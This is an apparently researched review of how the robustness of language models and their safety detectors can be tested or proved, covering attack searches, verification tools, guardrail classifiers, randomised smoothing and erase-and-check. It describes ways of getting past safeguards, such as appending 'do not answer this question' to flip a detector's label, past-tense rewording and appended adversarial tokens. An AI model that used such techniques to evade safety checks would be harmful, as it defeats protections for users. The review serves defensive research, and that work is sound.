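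Chen and colleagues call the table's figures for the randomised defences extremely loose upper bounds, so they do not accept the table as evidence that randomness works. A search depends on measuring whether its last change helped, but if the defence scrambles the input differently on every run, the score moves by chance and hides the effect of the change. Their search had not settled on a solution after 1,000 steps. They also think masking scored higher than character changes mainly because it adds more randomness, so the gap of roughly 20 percentage points is not evidence that masking is safer.

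They know of an addition that the search missed. A plain sentence such as "do not answer this question" fits within twenty tokens, and adding it makes a randomised safety detector label the harmful request as safe. They think this could reduce the detector's worst-case robustness to 0%.

This counterexample is odd because a request followed by an instruction not to answer it is arguably harmless, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The detector's new label may therefore be correct. If so, the zero arises because the perturbation set includes texts with a different correct label, which was also the problem with simvastatin and rosuvastatin. Either way, the true value for 20 added tokens could still be anywhere between zero and the figures in the table, and the lower bounds that Chen and colleagues prove for randomised defences mostly apply to much smaller changes.

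The three models are small and old by current standards, so the exact results may not carry over to the systems that hospitals and law firms buy. An outside attacker also rarely has full access to a commercial model. But neither point would raise the lower bound.

### From tested questions to new ones

Test scores are also supposed to predict how a model will do on questions outside the test, but that prediction fails if the model has already seen the test. Developers train LLMs on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many exam questions appear next to their answers. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions in a medical test during training. If it gets 70% of the other questions right, it scores 79% on the test, but it would still score 70% on new questions of the same difficulty from patients.

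Schwinn and colleagues say that leakage of test questions into training data was one reason progress in machine learning was hard to measure even before LLMs. Safety tests now commonly reuse a public list of known attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues. These tests have a similar weakness, since developers can tune a defence until it blocks everything on the list. Leaked questions can also distort an error rate estimated from a sample, however large the sample is. They don't affect a worst-case proof, because it covers every input in its set, whether or not the model has memorised it.

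Even without leakage, passing every tested question would not guarantee robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a small example of a classifier that takes one number and outputs 1 if the number is above about 0.6946 and 0 otherwise. They trained it on the points 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At each of these points, no change smaller than about 0.0054 alters the output, so a tester who checks only these five points will conclude that the classifier is robust. But at the threshold itself, an arbitrarily small change can alter the output.

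Every classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary where a small change to the input changes the label. If a question labeled "safe" is turned into an equally long one labeled "unsafe" by replacing one token at a time, at least one replacement must change the label. This argument rules out a guarantee of stability around every possible input. Nobody should want such a guarantee anyway, because "allergic" and "not allergic" need different answers. A guarantee around one particular question can still be valid, although it does not extend to the next question. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile.

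The final gap is between average-case and worst-case performance. Suppose each of 100 questions has 10,000 harmless rewordings, and the model fails on one rewording of each question. Its average success rate is 99.99%, but its worst-case robustness is 0% because every question has a rewording that breaks it. Improving one number does not necessarily improve the other. Chen and colleagues say that current adversarial training of LLMs improves average-case robustness but not worst-case robustness.

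How much the average failure rate matters depends on who chooses the words. Patients don't search for phrasing that will mislead a triage system, so a clinic can plan around the average. At a rate of 0.01%, a service that handles a million messages a year should still expect about 100 failures. The other side in a contract negotiation has more of a motive to look for phrasing that causes a failure. A lawyer who knows that the opposing firm reviews drafts with a certain model could try clauses on the same model until it fails to flag one, and the average rate would then offer little protection.

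### Measuring progress in language models

Schwinn and colleagues argue that work on LLMs risks repeating the old cycle from image research under harder conditions. An image label is either right or wrong, but people disagree about which LLM outputs are harmful, and the models that judge those outputs make mistakes. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to reproduce.

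Some older ways of checking an attack also don't work for LLMs. With images, testers could remove every limit on the size of the change, and if the attack didn't then always succeed, something was wrong with it. Automated attacks on LLMs often fail even with no limits, so testers learn little from this check.

They propose studying narrower problems with measurable answers. For example, developers could train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. A successful input is then known to exist, so any failure to find one is a failure of the search, as in the GPT-2 experiment. They also want more work on open models that stay fixed, with shared leaderboards.

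Narrow tests are less realistic, so they can miss weaknesses that appear in real use. People discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Narrow tests look more promising for medicine and law, where some questions that practitioners ask have checkable answers. Lawyers, for example, ask whether a limitation period has expired, and the answer can be checked.

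Schwinn and colleagues also expected fewer outsiders to break LLM defences than had broken image defences, because the work is so expensive. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 LLM defences later the same year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their result does not show that outsiders can afford such tests.

### What testing does better than proof

Testing can cover things that no proof yet covers, such as a worried patient's tone or a multi-turn conversation where the user pushes for a particular answer. It can also cover the complete product, including document search and the software around the model. Testing can expose mistakes in the proofs, too. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the proof, the software or one of the assumptions must be wrong.

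A defence with no worst-case robustness may also be useful against attackers with limited knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran six attacks whose designers knew the underlying model but not the defence. On Llama-2, a simple safety reminder in the prompt stopped every attempt, although the same reminder had scored 0% against the search with full knowledge of the system. On Vicuna, it stopped between 26% and 94% of attempts, depending on the attack. Chen and colleagues call such defences the most practical ones available, since real attackers seldom know much about the system. The protection lasts only until attackers learn how the defence works, so it suits an internal tool for logged-in clinicians better than a public chatbot that anyone can probe for months.

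The same tests showed that a randomised defence, the kind for which Chen and colleagues could prove guarantees, can make a model less safe against attacks that the proofs do not cover. One such attack used long, natural-looking prompts. Vicuna withstood it 66% of the time with no defence but only 16% of the time with random token replacement. This defence replaces random tokens and then tries to restore the text before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the restoration reworded the requests so that the harm was harder to recognise. A hospital that relied on the proof alone would not have known about this risk.

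## Can the network itself be verified mathematically?

The most direct way to prove a lower bound on a model's worst-case robustness is to treat the network as a long formula and work out which outputs it can produce for a given set of inputs. The numbers in the formula are the network's parameters, or weights, which developers set by training and then leave fixed.

### Exact answers for small networks

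A simple neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, and activation functions, which transform each sum nonlinearly. Verification research mostly uses the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that applies the activation function is called a neuron.

If every neuron's sum stayed on one side of zero, the network would be linear over that set of inputs, and finding its largest output would be easy. But usually some neurons have sums that are positive for some of the inputs and negative for others. With $n$ such neurons, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of signs to consider.

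In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities or proves that there are none. The user enters the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the desired property, for example "the label changes". A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every permitted input. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these mismatches as it goes, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough.

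The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, so a naive search could face $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations. The original proofs took seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification tools.

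Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems of this type, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. One of the contest's benchmarks consists of such problems converted into networks. Each input stands for a variable, and the outputs reach certain values only if the inputs solve the problem. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

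NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out a fast proof for one particular network. LLMs generally use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes verification with smooth functions as at least as hard.

### Bounds instead of exact answers

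Most current tools begin with a method that takes less computation. They compute a range for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain its true value but may be wider than necessary. The simplest version is interval bound propagation.

1. Give each input a lowest and a highest value.
2. For each sum in the next layer, compute the lowest possible result by taking the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the highest result.
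3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the range, and repeat for every layer.
4. Compare the scores for the labels at the end. If the lowest possible score for the current label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted input can change the label. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

The method is sound, and it takes little more work than running the network. Its weakness shows up in a very small example. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the network makes two copies of it and subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives

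$$x - x \in [0.9 - 1.1,\; 1.1 - 0.9] = [-0.2,\; 0.2]$$

because it treats the two copies as though they could vary separately. If the label changes when this result exceeds 0.1, the method returns "unknown", even though no input can change the label.

The slack then carries into the next layer, which adds its own. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider a layer that outputs the sum and difference of two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Applying that layer twice doubles the first input, so its true range is [−2, 2], but the interval bound is [−4, 4]. If a network kept repeating this layer, the intervals would be 4,096 times too wide after 24 layers and nearly 17 million times after 48.

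The same thing happens in real networks, whose layers differ. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds in small networks that classify digits with intervals. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. They were still valid, but a range that wide can rarely show that a label is stable.

The tighter bounds come from CROWN, a method that writes each bound as a linear formula in the original inputs. In the first example the formula is $x - x$, and the two terms cancel. A ReLU isn't linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

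$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Take a network that computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its largest output is 1. Intervals bound each part by 1 and the sum by 2, whereas the lines bound the sum by $(x+1)/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1$, which is exact. Usually the lines leave some slack at each undecided neuron.

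If the bounds are still too loose, the tool can split a neuron into two cases, one where its sum is positive and one where it is negative, compute tighter bounds for each, and keep splitting. This method, called branch and bound, reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. However, each split can double the work, so the running time can again grow exponentially.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB to compute bounds for a batch of inputs to a network with a single wide hidden layer, although its weights took up about 4 GB. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory needed on each, but it also made the bounds looser in deeper networks. A second way of splitting the work reduced memory use by 34–39% without changing the bounds.

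### Why transformers are harder

LLMs are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through a step called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1,

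$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and the output is the average of the values with these weights.

Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed parameters. Suppose that a query entry and a key entry both equal some unknown $t$ between −1 and 1. Their product is $t^2$, which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Straight lines also fit products poorly when both factors can vary a lot. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says that these approximations often cause false alarms, where a tool warns of a possible failure that no input can produce. Its method gets tighter bounds by expressing the limits on a product with ReLUs, for which good approximations already exist.

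Softmax causes a similar problem. With two tokens whose scores can each range from −1 to 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 5, their weighted average is always 5, but interval arithmetic ignores that the weights add up to 1 and returns a range from about 1.2 to 8.8. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) offers exact bounds for the softmax step, but it takes the ranges of the scores as given, so it doesn't correct any looseness in them. Some tools use zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities vary together. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that plain zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely, while more flexible versions have relied on solvers that take exponential time.

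Transformers also normalise the numbers for each token by dividing them by their own spread. If the spread could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, dividing by it could multiply the uncertainty by ten. Researchers often avoid the problem by changing the model. The vision transformers in the 2026 contest use batch normalisation, which divides by constants after training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes normalisation from a trained model the size of GPT-2.

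Text also makes verification harder because bound propagation needs a continuous set of inputs, while words are separate points in the embedding space. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) therefore encloses each word and its synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them. A proof over these shapes is sound because it covers every combination of the synonyms. But nearly all points in the shapes correspond to no word, so a tool may fail to certify a safe model because of an input that nobody could type. Inserting or deleting a word is harder to cover than replacing one because it shifts the position of every later token.

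Verification gets harder when the model generates text one token at a time. If the bounds prove that the first output token is the same for the whole set of inputs, the tool has only one continuation to follow when it moves on to the second. If two tokens remain possible, it has to follow both. Two possibilities at each of 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ responses. Sampling creates such branches even when the input doesn't change. A model that outputs a single label avoids this problem, so a triage system that outputs only 0, 1 or 2 would be a far better candidate for verification than one that writes advice.

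### From word substitutions to parts of GPT-2

Researchers first applied interval bounds to language in 2019. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) trained small text classifiers so that the bounds could prove them stable when words were swapped for similar ones. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended linear bounds to small transformers, and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) got tighter results with a type of zonotope. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework for certifying that language models stay fair when words are replaced by synonyms.

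Verification tools have become much better. Eight teams entered the 2025 contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 13 tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

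That rate is impressive, but participants proposed and voted for the problems, and the time limits had to fit within a few hours per benchmark. The vision transformers in these benchmarks are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The specifications allow each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 1/255, which is invisible to the eye.

The safeNLP benchmark is closer to clinical use. One of its two classifiers separates medical questions to a chatbot into two classes so that the chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. A language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into numbers. Altered versions of each sentence, with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, become points in a 30-dimensional space, and a box encloses these points. The tools have to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

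The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not Sentence-BERT, which handles most of the language processing. A certificate therefore covers the altered versions that the designers generated, because they know where Sentence-BERT places them. If a patient words the question in a new way, Sentence-BERT may place it outside the verified box.

The 2026 results also show that software implementing a sound method can be unsound. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, but 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs with rounded numbers, so verdicts very close to a boundary can depend on how the computer does the calculation. This difference in arithmetic would also matter for an LLM that can change its answer between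 identical runs.

Research on verifying language models has reached roughly the scale of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and the proofs cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about attention in the first two layers, using five text samples. Linear bounds were tighter than intervals on small models but looser on GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* proves a claim about a small circuit that closes quotation marks, for a declared list of 1,280 prompts. A computer could run the model on all of them, as a clinic could with the 1,440 triage messages, so the work is useful more for explaining the behaviour than for covering new inputs.

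Ladner and Althoff come closest to a method for the whole model. They study simplified networks that replace parts of an LLM to make its workings easier to understand, and they prove, layer by layer, how far each substitute can differ from the part it replaces. Ideally, the bounds on one layer would determine the set of inputs for the next, but those bounds become too loose. So they run the model on altered sentences, record the internal values at each layer, and draw a shape around them. Other permitted sentences may produce values outside that shape, where the proof doesn't apply.

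One proposal is to give each block of layers a box of permitted inputs and prove that the block's outputs stay within the next block's box. If this holds for every block, the proof covers the whole model. The boxes don't fit together yet; at the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example, the box is about five times too small.

Even perfect bounds would not have produced a stability certificate for many of these sentences. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a dictionary synonym changed the most probable next token in 21% of cases. (Some of those changes were probably harmless, or even correct, since dictionary synonyms often don't fit the context.)

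### A guardrail classifier with a proof

Companies often screen an LLM's prompts with a guardrail classifier, a smaller model that scores each prompt and blocks it if the score suggests harm. Because the classifier outputs a single number, it seems a good candidate for verification. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verified three such classifiers, which they had built themselves by training BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect toxic text.

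Each classifier has a transformer that turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers $h$, followed by one linear layer and a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the prompt if

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\Big) > \tau$$

The proof covers only this last step. It finds the lowest score in a box of values for $h$ by taking the low end of $h_i$ where $w_i$ is positive and the high end where $w_i$ is negative. With weights 2 and −1, a first entry between 1 and 3, a second between 0 and 1 and $b = 0$, the lowest sum is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 1$ and the lowest score is 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag every point in the box. The calculation is exact because approximation error cannot accumulate with only one layer.

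For Llama-3.1-8B, the last step has about 4,000 of the 8 billion parameters. The proof covers nothing between the text and $h$. A certified box would guarantee that the classifier flags any prompt whose $h$ falls inside it, but not that the $h$ of a reworded harmful prompt would fall there. A single box for Llama contained only 23% of unseen harmful prompts, and several smaller boxes raised this to 28% at best.

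No classifier passed. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the values of $h$ for 10,000 harmful prompts, and every configuration contained a point that the classifier would not flag. They can't turn such a point back into text, so it may not correspond to any prompt. But they also found real failures among the prompts used to draw the boxes, some with scores between 0.002 and 0.070. A box drawn around a prompt that the classifier misses must fail, so just testing the classifiers on the same 10,000 prompts would have revealed much of the problem.

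They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful values and calculated that the classifier would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures apply to real harmful prompts only to the extent that the distributions fit them. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test set.

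### The distance to deployed models

| Network | Parameters | What the specification covers |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifiers | 4,000 | the classifier after the embedding, for boxes around altered sentences |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | the whole network, for ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers in the 2026 contest | up to 76,000 | the whole network, for invisible changes to an image |
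| GPT-2 | 124 million | single layers or small circuits |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | the whole network, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| Llama-3.1-8B guardrail | 8 billion | the last linear layer and the sigmoid |

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the medical exam study by Bedi and colleagues, has about 920,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these vision transformers. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading commercial models.

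The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of parameters. VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2, but it has no attention or softmax weights inside it, which makes it simple enough for the contest to include specifications for the entire network. A specification that changes one pixel also leaves most of the input fixed, so the bounds start out narrow. Replacing a word with a synonym changes hundreds of numbers at once, often by a lot. A breakthrough in computing power alone would therefore not make it possible to verify an LLM, because the bounds would still be too loose.

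### Training for proofs, and what it costs

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. In certified training, the software computes bounds on the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow, which narrows the network's ranges.

The contest report gives results for image classifiers that Kaulen trained in this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier also proved that the network's label would stay correct under any permitted change. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

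A wider network raised ordinary accuracy for the smaller changes to 85.4%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3% of the images. It ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 14.3%, so the wider network's true robustness may be higher than the smaller one's. A hospital would find it hard to accept a loss of accuracy this large in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes. The loss might be different for language models, but certified training of a large LLM would require useful bounds through the full network during training, and nobody has those for GPT-2 yet.

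A Lipschitz bound is a simpler alternative. It limits how fast each label's score $f_i$ can change as the input moves:

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le K\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the top label leads the next one by a margin $m$, no input change smaller than $m/(2K)$, the certified radius, can alter the label. With a margin of 4 and $K = 2$, the radius is 1. Once $K$ is known, computing the radius from the margin takes one division per input.

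Finding a small $K$ for a deep network is difficult. The usual estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers. If each of 24 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, $K$ is about 17,000, and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0001. Developers can force every layer to have a constant of 1, but attention works by responding strongly to a few relevant tokens, and this constraint weakens that ability. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that global Lipschitz training reduces accuracy and yields certificates too weak to justify the loss. That fits the drug question, where the model has to react sharply when "simvastatin" becomes "rosuvastatin". A global constant limits that reaction as much as it limits the reaction to a typing error.

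### Access to the weights

Exact solvers, bound propagation and Lipschitz estimates all need the weights. Without them, a verifier can only send inputs and look at the answers, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that any sound verifier restricted in this way may have to try every input in the set. (Methods based on random sampling avoid this limit by allowing a small chance of error and by certifying an averaged version of the model or a failure rate.)

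These tools need access to the model's weights, so a hospital that runs an open-weight model could apply them itself, within the limits above, but a law firm that sends its questions to a company's servers could not. The company could run the verification and publish the result, but the firm would have to trust both the result and the company's assurance that the verified model is the one answering its questions. The organisers of the contest hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. This would reduce the need to trust the verification software, but checking a proof against the real model would still require its weights.

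## Can random changes to the input give a provable guarantee?

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of an input, and needs no access to the model's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It holds however erratic the model is, because it depends only on how much the altered copies of the original input overlap with those of a changed input. If the change is small, most of the changed input's copies could just as well have come from the original, so the vote cannot change much.

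For images, the software adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every colour value. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and $\sigma$ the spread of the noise. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the winning label's share is still at least

$$p_{adv} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

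where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as $d$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.98$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and colour values between 0 and 1, the certified radius is 1.03.

### Hiding tokens

Numerical noise cannot be added to a word such as "simvastatin", so text needs another kind of noise. The simplest kind replaces each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability $\beta$. Let $p_A$ now be the share of masked copies of a text $x$ that receive the right label, and let $x'$ be a text of the same length that differs from $x$ in $d$ tokens. The version of the bound that Chen and colleagues use for $x'$ takes four steps.

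1. The software masks each token independently, so it hides all $d$ changed tokens with probability $\beta^d$.
2. In those cases, nothing that distinguishes $x$ from $x'$ is visible. The masked copies are identical, and so are the model's labels.
3. In the other cases, a share of $1-\beta^d$, at least one changed token is visible. The worst possibility is that the model was right on all of these copies of $x$ and is wrong on all of these copies of $x'$.
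4. The right label therefore loses at most $1-\beta^d$ of the copies.

$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

If the right label must keep a share of at least $\tau$, the certified radius is the largest $d$ for which $\beta^d \ge 1 - p_A + \tau$. The software estimates $p_A$ from random samples and uses the low end of a confidence interval.

If $p_A = 0.98$ and the threshold is 0.5, the bound requires $\beta^d \ge 0.52$. With $\beta = 0.9$, it certifies up to six changed tokens, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it can't certify even one, because a single change lowers the guaranteed share from 0.98 to 0.08. At this $p_A$, a majority vote can certify a changed token only if the software hides at least 52% of the text.

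The setting that certifies six changes leaves two tokens visible in a 20-token question. If each drug name in the simvastatin question were one token, both names would be visible in only 1% of the copies. The model could still reach $p_A = 0.98$ by answering "not safe" to nearly every fragment. The certificate would be valid, but the system would also answer "not safe" about rosuvastatin, which would be wrong. Hiding more text strengthens the guarantee but makes the answer depend less on the question.

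### Images, and models that read both images and text

This problem is much smaller for images. With noise of spread 1 and a change of size 0.5, the noisy copies of the two images overlap by about 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three changed tokens, the masked copies of two texts overlap by only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues point out that an image label still gets a certificate when the model assigns it to just 60% of the noisy copies, whereas a text label assigned to 90% of the masked copies at $\beta = 0.1$ gets none.

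A vision-language model reads an image and a text together, and adding noise to the pixels can give a guarantee for changes to the image while the text stays fixed. Suppose such a model looks at an X-ray and answers "fracture" or "no fracture". The radius of 1.03 in the earlier example would cover switching one colour value from its minimum to its maximum. It would also cover changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, but only by about two thirds of one step each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee would not cover a different scanner, a slightly rotated film or a reworded question. Covering changes to the question as well would require adding noise to the words, and the masking bound would then apply again.

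### The threshold behind the published radii

Chen and colleagues nevertheless certify about two changed tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, where the example above certified none. They certify a safety detector, a model prompted to label requests as safe or unsafe. The smoothed detector blocks a request if as few as 4.6 in 100,000 altered copies are labeled unsafe, rather than taking a majority vote.

They chose this threshold by running the detector on altered copies of ordinary requests. If it raises no false alarm in 100,000 copies, the true rate of false alarms is at most 0.000046, at 99% confidence. Suppose it also flags every one of 100,000 altered copies of a harmful request, so that $p_A$ is at least 0.999954. The condition becomes

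$$0.1^d \ge 0.000046 + 0.000046 = 0.000092$$

and $d = 4$ passes, since $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. The noise is exactly what it was in the failed example. Almost all of the difference comes from moving the threshold from 0.5 to nearly zero. No radius above 4 is possible at these settings, however good the detector is. (They add that more than one miss in 100,000 would cut the radius to at most 1, although their formula seems to give 3 for two misses.)

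The low threshold means that the detector must be run many times, which the radius doesn't show. After four changes, the guarantee is only that at least 5.4 in 100,000 altered copies look harmful, so a single run of the detector has a guaranteed chance of about 1 in 18,500 of raising the alarm. At that rate, it takes about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one alarm. Chen and colleagues say in one place that users need only a small, fixed number of runs once the developer has certified the model, but elsewhere they concede that such a small threshold requires a large sample, which limits its practical use. Anyone who wants the guarantee to hold in operation needs the large sample.

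A near-zero threshold also works only if harmless inputs look nothing like harmful ones. This is roughly true of ordinary chat requests and requests for bombs, but not of patients' messages. For example, a smoothed detector for urgent symptoms might read "no fever since the chemotherapy", with the word "no" hidden in 10% of the copies. If the detector treats even a small share of those copies as urgent, it will send the patient to hospital. If it treats all of them as harmless, it will misclassify the same fragments when they come from a patient who does have a fever, and the bound can no longer certify that patient's message against one changed token.

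### Lower bounds and the human ceiling

For random changes other than masking, Chen and colleagues compute the bound as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing a bag of fixed capacity. Each possible altered copy $z$ is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting $z$ from the original text, and its value is the probability of getting $z$ from the changed text. The bag holds the copies that an imaginary detector labels correctly, and their weights must add up to $p_A$. The worst such detector is correct on copies that are common for the original text and rare for the changed text, so the solver packs copies in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first. The total value in the bag is $p_{adv}$.

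With masking, the ratio is always 0 or 1, and the method returns the formula above. Replacing tokens at random gives at least as good a bound as masking does for the same $p_A$, but the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. If the detector's score can take any value from 0 to 1, the solver's result is the best bound that can be calculated from $p_A$ alone, because a detector as bad as the imaginary one could exist. Certifying a larger radius would require another fact about the real detector, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change.

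The table gives the average certified radius on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with $\beta = 0.1$. The first two columns are in tokens and the third is in characters.

| Detector | Tokens masked | Tokens replaced | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
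| Human ceiling | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last row shows that a radius of two tokens, though small, is close to the maximum possible. "How to make a bomb" becomes "how to make a cake" when one word changes. A detector should block the first request and allow the second, so the right radius around the first is zero. In general, if changing $K$ words can make a request harmless, no correct detector can have a radius above $K - 1$. On these requests that limit averages 2.12, and GPT-4o comes within about 0.1 of it.

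A certificate can also exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling is right, this is no improvement, because the detector is then certified to block some requests that are no longer harmful. In these experiments, a separate language model guesses the hidden words before the detector reads each copy. When GPT-4o did the guessing, the average radius of the Llama-3-8B detector rose from 1.82 to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o restores words using grammar, which their keyword-based ceiling ignores. But GPT-4o's instructions also included a worked example about making a bomb, which may have biased its guesses toward harmful text. When Vicuna or Llama-3 did the guessing, they produced irrelevant text and the radius was zero, so the guarantee depends heavily on the guessing model.

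Radii are larger when the attacker may only add text at the end. In this case, the software leaves the original request unchanged, pads it with 50 arbitrary tokens and randomly replaces tokens in the added part. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average certified length of the addition was 3.72 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$, 6.41 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 11.47 at $\beta = 0.5$. The paper's abstract gives 6.41 as the result for GPT-4o, but the results list it under Llama-3-8B. The 6.41 also depends on a threshold that seems to be misstated. The paper gives 0.00046 for $\beta = 0.25$, but the masking formula then allows at most five tokens, and the reported average for masking is 6.57. A threshold of 0.000046 would allow seven, so Chen and colleagues probably used that value here too.

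### Erasing the end of the text

Additions at the end also have a much simpler remedy. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, by Kumar and colleagues (2023), introduced erase-and-check. This method runs a safety detector on the full text, then erases tokens from the end one at a time, up to a chosen number, and runs the detector again after each erasure. It blocks the request if the detector flags any version.

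Suppose an attacker appends at most 20 tokens to a harmful request. One of the 21 versions is then the original request. If the detector flags it, the system blocks the attack, whatever the added tokens are. This proof requires no averaging and no bound on overlap, and the certified detection rate equals the detector's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. The software has to test every length because, as Chen and colleagues note, a defence that always deletes exactly two tokens protects against additions of two tokens but not against an addition of one.

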